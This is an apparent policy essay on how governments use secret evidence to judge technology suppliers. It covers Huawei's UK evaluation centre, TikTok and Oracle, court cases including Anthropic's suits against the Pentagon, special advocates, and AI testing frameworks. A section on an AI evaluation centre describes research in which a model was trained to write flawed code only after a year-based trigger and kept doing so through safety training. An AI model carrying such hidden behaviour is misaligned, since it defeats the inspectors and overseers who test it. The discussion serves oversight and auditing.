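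The evidence on Chinese intentions came mostly from intelligence. The committee's 2013 report disclosed a 2008 warning from MI5 that China could, in theory, exploit flaws in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network. It also quoted a warning by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, that such an attack "would be very difficult to detect or prevent". But asterisks replaced several passages on the subject, including whole paragraphs in the chapter on security concerns. The public therefore could not see all the intelligence on China's plans, although it could see technical findings such as the number of unsafe commands in a base station.

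Seven years later, advice from the NCSC (2020) gave both kinds of reason for treating Huawei as a "high risk vendor". One was poor engineering, and the evidence for it was public in the board's reports. The NCSC also wrote that a Chinese intelligence law of 2017 could oblige Huawei to harm Britain, and that China had carried out cyberattacks against British interests and would continue to do so. The text of the law is public, but how Beijing would use it against a company that depends on foreign customers is a matter of judgement that inspecting code could not have settled.

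### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the UK government decided to let Huawei stay, with restrictions. Telephone companies had to keep its equipment out of the "core", the most sensitive part of their networks, where they manage calls and customer data. Huawei could supply at most 35% of the equipment in the outer parts of a 5G network. The NCSC admitted that this figure was a judgement rather than a calculation. It told MPs that cybersecurity concerns alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

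US officials disagreed, arguing that 5G blurred the line between the core and the rest of the network, and 42 members of Congress wrote to British MPs to urge a ban. On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer use American technology to design its chips or have them made, even outside the United States.

The NCSC published a summary of why this changed its advice. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which would be difficult and risky given its record. Or it could try to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Either way, the evaluation centre would have to examine unfamiliar products, and perhaps unfamiliar design tools, with staff who were already hard to recruit. The centre was also under sanctions because it belonged to Huawei, so Huawei could not lawfully send it the affected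 equipment and designs. The NCSC concluded that it would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the new equipment.

On 14 July the government banned telephone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. It estimated that its decisions that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

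The NCSC's reasoning about chips rested largely on public facts, and engineers with no clearance could judge it. It gives a good reason to stop buying new equipment, but a much weaker one to remove old equipment, which the sanctions had not changed. In its updated advice, the NCSC said its safeguards would still cover the 5G equipment already in use. The order to remove that equipment therefore probably owed more to American diplomatic pressure, or to a general distrust of China, than to anything the evaluation centre had found or could no longer check.

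The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into either decision. The centre stayed open, and on 1 November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company that was not under sanctions. But the board complained in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. It gave few details of the dispute, but blamed uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill.

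### When ministers may keep a direction secret

That bill became the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Until then, companies had followed the advice on Huawei without any legal obligation to do so. The Act lets a minister name a supplier in a "designation notice" and then issue a "designated vendor direction" that requires telephone companies to limit their use of the supplier's equipment or remove it. The minister may issue a direction only after judging it necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover.

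The minister must normally put a copy of each notice and direction before Parliament, which makes it public. But the Act has several exceptions:

- The minister may withhold the whole document if showing it to Parliament would be contrary to national security.
- The minister may publish it with parts removed, either for national security or because they would unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests.
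- The minister may leave out the reasons, even from the copy that goes to the company, if national security requires it.
- The minister may forbid a company to reveal that a direction exists.

The minister decides whether each exception applies. If a direction is entirely secret, MPs don't know to ask about it, and customers may notice only that their telephone company has changed suppliers. While the bill was in the Commons, MPs proposed that the Intelligence and Security Committee should receive any direction that ministers kept from Parliament, but the government rejected the proposal. That decision is hard to justify, because the committee had already investigated Huawei with access to secret material, and its members could have read a direction without making it public.

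This danger has a precedent in the telecoms law of 1984, which contained a similar power to give secret directions. Ministers used that power for years to obtain call records in bulk from telephone companies, and the government admitted this only in November 2015.

The government published its directions on Huawei. In October 2022 it designated the company and sent a direction to 35 telephone companies, turning the 2027 deadline into a legal duty. By then the policy had been public for two years, so secrecy would have achieved little. A direction against a supplier unknown to the public would better test how ministers use the exceptions to publication.

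### Oracle and the code behind TikTok

The United States considered a similar audit for TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or to influence what they watched. In August 2022 TikTok offered the government a draft agreement under which Oracle, an American cloud computing company, would store American users' data and inspect TikTok's source code.

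The plan avoided the problem that the engineers in Banbury had been unable to solve. Oracle would compile the inspected code itself and deliver the app to the app stores. Because American users would get Oracle's binary, Oracle would not need to compare it with ByteDance's.

The government still judged the plan insufficient, and explained why in the court case over a 2024 law forcing ByteDance to sell or close the American app. According to the Justice Department, TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review, and ByteDance would keep changing the code in the meantime. ByteDance's engineers in China would go on developing the video recommendation system, and some data on Americans would still reach the company. The government did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and doubted its own ability to detect violations.

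The number of lines is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the British engineers found hundreds of problems in Huawei's code without reading every line. They chose the most important products and searched them with software.

The objection about recommendations is more serious. If TikTok began to show fewer videos about Taiwan, the cause might be a small change in how the system weighs viewers' interests, and an inspector could easily mistake this for ordinary tuning. Oracle could have compared what users saw before and after the change, but it would have had to know which topics to watch.

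As with Huawei, part of the government's case against TikTok rested on classified evidence about China's intentions, which code inspection could not have tested. The January 2026 settlement changed the app's owners but kept Oracle as its security checker. ByteDance's share fell to just under 20%, while Oracle and two other investors took 15% each. Oracle has less reason than ByteDance to hide a flaw, but as a part-owner it is less independent than the inspector the draft agreement would have provided.

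### An evaluation centre for AI models

A centre for AI could work much like the one in Banbury. The developer would pay for it, and the government would give the staff security clearance, who would inspect the model at a secure site. Some of the work would be easier than it was with Huawei, but some would be impossible.

| What inspectors want to know | Huawei's equipment | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
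| Is the inspected version the one in use? | Compile the source code and compare | Compare digital fingerprints of the model files, and check the filters and instructions around them |
| Did the developer make it in the way it says? | Repeat the build | Repeating the training would usually cost too much and might not give the same model |
| Does it have ordinary faults? | Search the code and attack the equipment | Test the model and attack its safeguards |
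| Did someone hide a harmful behaviour in it? | A planted flaw may look like a mistake | The behaviour may appear only after a trigger that the inspectors do not guess |
| Will a hostile state exploit it? | Needs intelligence | Needs intelligence |

The biggest difference is that an AI model has no source code that explains its behaviour. Its abilities come from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, which inspectors can't read as they would a program. They can examine the ordinary software around the model, such as the filter that blocks dangerous requests, but for the model itself they have to rely mostly on tests, with some help from research that tries to interpret the weights.

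Tests can miss a behaviour that somebody has hidden. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and flawed code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An inspector who tested the model only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

AI developers also change their services often. The centre in Banbury had to examine five versions of one 5G base station in 2019 because Huawei had supplied different software to different customers. An AI company can change a filter in an afternoon without changing the model, so a centre auditing AI services would need a record of every change and the right to test again.

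In June 2026 such a centre could have tried the reported jailbreak on Fable 5 and on weaker models and published the comparison within days, so the public would not have had to rely on Anthropic's test of its own product. The centre could also have checked whether Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique, and how many harmless requests it blocked by mistake. The legal reason the Commerce Department gave for its order was that a foreign military was trying to get hold of the model, and the centre could not have said whether that was true. But if the centre had reported that the jailbreak was minor, the department would have had to defend the order on its intelligence alone.

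## Courts that see evidence one side cannot

If Anthropic had sued over the June 2026 directive, the government could have given a judge the intelligence behind it as closed evidence, without showing it to the company. A judge can cancel the decision, which no adviser, inspector general or auditor can do. But judges rely on each side to point out the other's mistakes, and a company can't do that with evidence it hasn't seen.

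### How a case with secret evidence runs

American courts usually review a government decision on the administrative record, the file of documents that officials had when they decided. When part of the file is classified, a case goes roughly like this:

1. The agency gives the company the unclassified documents, and copies of some others with the secret passages blacked out.
2. It files the full version with the judge alone. Lawyers call this "ex parte", meaning without the other side, and "in camera", meaning in private.
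3. The company's lawyers argue from what they have, and may have to guess what the blacked-out passages contain.
4. The judge decides whether the public documents are enough to settle the case. If they aren't, she can read the secret ones.
5. She publishes her ruling, and may put any secret reasoning in a separate version that the company can't read.

Federal judges do not need security clearances, although their clerks do. The government therefore can't stop a judge from seeing a file by refusing her a clearance, as it can with an adviser. It can't choose the judge either, because courts assign most cases at random.

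Judges who see classified evidence rarely second-guess the intelligence, reasoning that officials know more about foreign threats than judges do. When they review an agency's findings of fact, they often require only "substantial evidence". This standard is less demanding than its name suggests, requiring only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

Courts have sometimes upheld the government's claim of secrecy without examining the evidence themselves. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of an air force bomber that had been testing secret equipment. The government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted its reasons without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment, but the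 courts refused to reopen the case.

### Ralls and the right to unclassified evidence

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had argued its case to the committee, but officials never showed the company the evidence against it.

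In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government denied Ralls its constitutional right to due process when the president took the company's property. Officials should first have told Ralls what they planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not make them disclose anything classified, and it did not question the president's judgement that the company's wind farms were a threat. The parties settled in 2015, so no court found out whether a reply would have changed the result.

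This right helps most when officials have made a mistake in a document they can share. If an agency's main reason is classified, a company can receive everything *Ralls* entitles it to and still not know what it is alleged to have done.

### TikTok and the public record

When TikTok challenged the 2024 law that forced ByteDance to sell or close the American app, the government gave the judges classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the court had not used the secret evidence, because doing so would raise serious constitutional concerns.

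The public record was enough because the government only had to show that Congress had good reason to fear that China could get data on some 170 million American users, not that China had already misused the app. Nobody disputed that TikTok collected a great deal of data, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction of what China might do with that power. Anyone could therefore read the whole basis for the ruling, but the Court did not test the classified claims about China's intentions.

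### DJI and the blacked-out section

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, got a more complicated result in August 2026. The Pentagon had put it on a yearly list of "Chinese military companies", which may not contract with the Defense Department. After DJI sued over an earlier listing, the Pentagon listed it again. The Pentagon gave DJI a redacted report with the reasons and filed the full report with the judge alone.

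Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to establish that DJI received help from China's military planners and that it contributed to China's defence industry. DJI could read some of the report's reasons for the first claim, but officials had blacked out everything but the heading in the section on the second.

The trial judge upheld the listing without reading the full report, relying on public facts from elsewhere in it and on the Pentagon lawyers' arguments. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was a mistake. Judges must assess an agency's decision by the reasons the agency itself gave, and the hidden reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers were now citing. The appeals court sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the secret section and consider whether DJI or its lawyers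 should have some access to it.

This victory stops government lawyers from replacing a secret reason with a more presentable public one. But the judge may now read a document that DJI cannot, and DJI could lose without learning why. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in TikTok's case because it was reviewing a law passed by Congress, not an agency's finding of fact.

DJI lost on the section it could partly read. The Pentagon had cited a news article that named DJI as one of 1,636 officially recognised technology centres in China and described the subsidies and tax breaks for such centres. DJI's lawyers said it had never received help through this recognition. Garcia ruled that officials could reasonably infer that it had, and that a lawyer's denial could not outweigh the article. The article was enough under the "substantial evidence" test, though it would be weak evidence in an ordinary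 trial.

DJI also complained that it had received no warning before the listing. In support, it argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors on the same list. Hesai showed that the label automatically barred it from certain government contracts, which DJI had not argued. Before acting against a company in Hesai's position, the government must give it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. The court still left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

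A 2024 amendment by Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for every company on the unclassified list, so some of its reasoning is public without a lawsuit. When the Pentagon listed DJI again in June 2026, it gave several new reasons, including a "Single Champion" award from the Chinese government. DJI and anyone else can now try to check those reasons.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

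Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began months before the jailbreak. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to lift them, and it refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

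One of those laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has its own route to court. A company notified of its exclusion can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
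| Court | A federal trial court, with one judge | The D.C. Circuit, with three judges |
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | The 2018 Act |
| Whose possible sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, and the orders from Trump and Hegseth | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
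| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The government won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that the government had filed the entire record publicly. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

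Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company first saw this reasoning after it sued. It then gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael repeated his warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

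The Pentagon's most alarming technical claim did not last long once people who understood the technology could answer it, which is the best evidence in either case for letting a company see the reasons against it. If the memo had been classified, Judge Rita Lin might have read it alone, with nobody to tell her it was wrong.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have made the same assessment even if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for about two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. The day after the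 designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, since it gave no warning and could not show that the matter was urgent. The procurement law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had a different job, had supplied it.

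Lin set aside the designation and decided that Anthropic should have a permanent injunction, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She ruled for the government on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers.

Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander could reasonably want a supplier that imposes no such conditions. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weak reason to tell contractors to stop buying Claude for work unconnected with the military. The government did not defend that part of Hegseth's order in court.

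### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and confirmed it in early June. Anthropic complained that officials should have told it sooner.

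In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the 2018 Act covers. They held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and that he had acted within the Act and the Constitution.

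Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried about its unpredictability. Lin had reasoned that if every advanced AI model is a black box, this cannot be what makes Anthropic dangerous, which left only the Pentagon's loss of trust. Katsas and Rao suggested that unpredictable technology and a distrusted supplier might together be reason enough to exclude the company. On that view, officials have more freedom to exclude an AI company when people understand less about how AI models work.

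Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, despite Michael's efforts to find some, and called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict between the courts. The government could much more easily bring an American company with no hostile motive under the 2018 Act. But Katsas and Rao also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments, which were close to the ones that had persuaded Lin. The courts also disagreed about urgency. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but officials can act first if national security urgently requires it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that national security did require this, whereas Lin, ruling on the other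 designation, found no urgency.

The Washington case does not appear to have depended on secret evidence either. The majority took the Pentagon's reasons largely from a memo by Michael, which Henderson discussed in open court. Because those reasons are public, anyone can see that the judges disagreed mainly over how far to trust the Pentagon's judgement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also calls the decision troubling for contractors in general.

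The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 Act, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on civilian work. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision.

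### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

When a case depends on secret evidence, a court can let a lawyer with a security clearance read it for the side that cannot see it. Britain introduced these lawyers, called special advocates, for immigration cases in 1997 and has since used them in other areas. A 2013 law allows secret evidence in most kinds of civil case, including a company's claim against the government.

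The special advocate can talk freely to the excluded party until she reads the closed evidence, but after that she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. In a hypothetical case, a secret report describes a meeting in Singapore on 3 March between an AI company's chief engineer and a Chinese official. The engineer was in hospital that day and could easily prove it. The special advocate can look for inconsistencies in the report and argue that its source is unreliable, but she can't ask the company where its engineer was.

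In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on control orders, which placed severe restrictions on terrorism suspects. It held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. The government then had to disclose more or give up the order, and in some cases it gave up the order. This is fairly strong evidence that disclosure can change results, although the change came more from the disclosure rule than from the advocates' skill. British courts have not applied the rule to every kind of case.

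Special advocates sometimes find errors that judges would probably have missed. The Home Office gave contradictory evidence about the same false passport in two men's cases, and this emerged in 2006 because one special advocate happened to be working on both.

Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, is the closest British parallel to Anthropic. In 2009 the Treasury banned British financial firms from dealing with the bank because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court heard secret evidence in the case in 2013, in its first ever closed hearing, and then said that the evidence had made no difference to its reasoning. It cancelled the ban because the Treasury had not let the bank respond beforehand and could not justify singling it out from other Iranian banks.

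The government and other parties made about 50 applications to use closed evidence under the 2013 law in its first five years. Nobody can calculate how often special advocates changed the outcome, because many cases settle and parts of the judgments are secret. Most of the advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were inherently unfair. They have complained that in practice they can't call their own experts. That would be a serious weakness in a case about AI, since few barristers could tell whether a secret report had exaggerated how serious a jailbreak was.

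Canada provides a rough before-and-after comparison. Its government can use a "security certificate" to detain and deport a foreigner on secret evidence. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the procedure because nobody could challenge that evidence for the accused. Parliament added special advocates to do so in 2008, and the government issued new certificates against five men. Judges had upheld earlier certificates against four of them. Under the new system, judges upheld the certificates against two of those four and quashed the other two. The fifth man's case collapsed in 2009 after the government withdrew evidence it did not want to disclose.

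Five cases are too few to prove much, and the courts had also ordered Canada's intelligence service to keep and disclose more of its original notes. But the judges had been reading secret evidence in these cases for years, and they became much harder to convince when someone was there to challenge it.

### Outside lawyers in the US surveillance court

The US surveillance court that approved the Carter Page applications normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to keep a panel of at least five outside lawyers who are eligible for clearances. Its judges should appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they decide it would not be appropriate.

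| | Britain | Canada | US surveillance court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the lawyer | The Attorney General, usually following the excluded party's preference | The judge, from a government list | The judge, usually from the court's panel |
| Whose side the lawyer takes | The excluded party's | The excluded party's | Nobody's; the lawyer advises the court |
| What the lawyer sees | The closed evidence | The closed evidence | What the court considers relevant |
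| Contact with the person affected after reading it | Only with the court's permission | Only with the judge's permission | None, because the target does not know of the case |
| What can follow | The court can reject the evidence or make the government choose between disclosing it and not using it | Much the same | The judge can accept or ignore the advice |

The court appoints these lawyers in a handful of matters a year, compared with hundreds of surveillance applications. They mostly argue about law and procedure, so they would not usually have been able to catch the factual errors in the Page applications.

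Outside lawyers have had some success in challenging general rules. In 2018 the court asked three of them about the FBI's practice of searching section 702 data for information about Americans. It agreed with part of their criticism and found the FBI's procedures inadequate. After the government lost an appeal, the FBI had to start recording which searches concerned Americans and writing down its reasons before reading the contents of their messages. In 2015 a judge had rejected similar objections from an outside lawyer.

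American courts have less experience letting a private party's own lawyer read classified evidence in a civil case. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury, which had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, should have considered giving the charity's lawyer such access or writing an unclassified summary. The judges then read the classified file themselves and still upheld the charity's designation as a terrorist organisation. DJI's trial judge can now consider similar access for its lawyers, but the government decides who gets a clearance and will probably resist.

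### People who cannot bring a case

All these protections work only if someone can sue. In an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can put right. Secrecy can make standing impossible to prove. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

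Anthropic plainly had standing in its two cases. A person who only used Claude at work would have more trouble, since the special route under the 2018 Act is for companies notified of an exclusion. The customer who sued over the June 2026 directive could at least point to the loss of a service. But Congress has exempted decisions under the export-control law from the usual rules for judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. The government also lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, and courts usually dismiss a case when nothing is left to remedy.

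People who had to wait for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at officials' request, would have had an even weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users accused officials of pressing companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the users lacked standing, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts and the users could not trace particular removals to the government. An official who restricts an AI model by telephone rather than by written order is therefore much less likely to face a judge. Anyone may sue for government records under freedom-of-information law, as has happened over the AI framework, but such a suit decides only whether officials must release a document, not whether they made a good decision.

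## What can be published without exposing the secret

American freedom-of-information law requires an agency to release whatever parts of a document it can reasonably separate from the secret ones. Officials could treat decisions based on classified intelligence the same way. A decision to restrict an AI model because of such intelligence has at least eight parts, and most of them would be of little use to a spy.

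| Part of the decision | What publishing it could give away | The June 2026 order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Little, once the restriction has taken effect | Anthropic announced it |
| Legal basis | Almost nothing, since the laws are public | Came out in a leaked letter |
| Threshold | Roughly what officials fear | Unpublished, if there was one |
| Test | Questions that developers could train a model to pass | Unpublished |
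| Evidence | Sources and methods, or an attack that still works | Anthropic described Amazon's report; any intelligence is still secret |
| Outcome | Little | Users saw the models disappear |
| Duration | Little | No published end date; access returned after 19 days |
| Dissent | Sometimes, which agency has the better evidence | None known, and other departments did not review the order |

The test and the evidence most often need protection. Even a date can expose an informant, for instance if officials restrict a model the day after a private meeting in Beijing. They can usually avoid this by giving only the month or by publishing later.

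### Public thresholds with secret tests

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Michelle De Mooy, 2026) suggests export controls as a model. For decades the United States has published the thresholds at which a product needs a licence but kept its methods of assessing the danger classified.

A chip maker can work out whether a US export threshold covers a chip before building it, without knowing what intelligence persuaded officials to choose that threshold. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set a threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, so its maker needs a licence to sell it to China. At 500 trillion it would score 4,000 and fall below this threshold,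 although a second rule, on how tightly the computing power is packed, might still cover it.

Public thresholds have two drawbacks. Companies can design products to fall just below them, as Nvidia did after the first chip rules of 2022, and the government had to rewrite those rules a year later. Outsiders can also infer part of a secret from a threshold. In the 1990s the United States made it easy to export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. Outsiders reasonably inferred that the NSA could break such encryption, but they could not infer how.

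AI models have no equally good measure. Several laws use the amount of computation in training, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a developer can estimate in advance. De Mooy calls this a screen rather than a definition of risk, because more efficient training, or later adjustments that take little computation, can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold. She would keep a public screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, and leave the detailed hacking tests classified.

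Officials could also describe the threshold in words, such as this invented example: "can build a complete working attack on an up-to-date web browser without human help". A foreign intelligence service would learn very little about the test questions from that description. But anyone could have compared it with OpenAI's published browser tests of GPT-5.6, in which the model found bugs without completing an attack, and seen that the model fell below the threshold on those results.

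Export controls set public thresholds, but the Commerce Department can bypass them with a confidential "is informed" letter, as it did against Anthropic. Public thresholds work as a model only if officials use that exception sparingly and publish their reasons afterwards.

### The halt to public test reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

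The Journal's sources linked the halt to fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the executive order had given the centre's work to somebody else. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The public therefore could not tell whether the reports had stopped because they were dangerous or because the centre had lost that dispute.

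Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should run classified tests, but asked for the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the centre had revealed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid them. His example is strong because a capable attacker can already download those models and test them.

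The halt may not have been complete. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The summary in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) refers to an omission from the centre's latest work, which suggests that the centre was still publishing some assessments.

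By November the centre had no permanent leader, and "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings. Outsiders can't check whether that has happened if the findings are unpublished.

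On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI model gives its user (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The government thus invited public discussion of how to test models while withholding the threshold and most of the results, roughly the reverse of export controls.

### A finished framework that only participants may read

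On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. The tests and thresholds were classified, but the official also declined to describe the framework itself, which was unclassified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued for the document, quotes the official in its *Complaint* (2026) as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

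*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework. The next day officials went through the final version with companies, and three sources told Axios that there was no plan to publish it. A company outside the process could not find out what it would have to do to join.

The objections came from inside and outside Congress. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework (Gold, *Left-right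 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

The administration might have had reasons it did not give. Companies may negotiate more openly in private, and officials may want to change a new procedure without a public argument each time. These are reasons to keep drafts private, but they are much weaker once officials have finished the document and are using it to decide who gets a model first.

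### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies and trusted partners taking part, and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, which the executive order had called for. It deliberately did not ask for the classified tests and thresholds. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks the agencies to say what proportion of each document they cannot disclose and how the secret material is spread through it.

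It sued on 1 September and asked for a quick answer, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and old rules soon lose their value. Even simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

The first 132 pages of records came within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little beyond the names of two officials in the conversation. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the key documents.

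The White House supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal exemption claimed for it. The name comes from a 1973 court case. The index covers 30 records and 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
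| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
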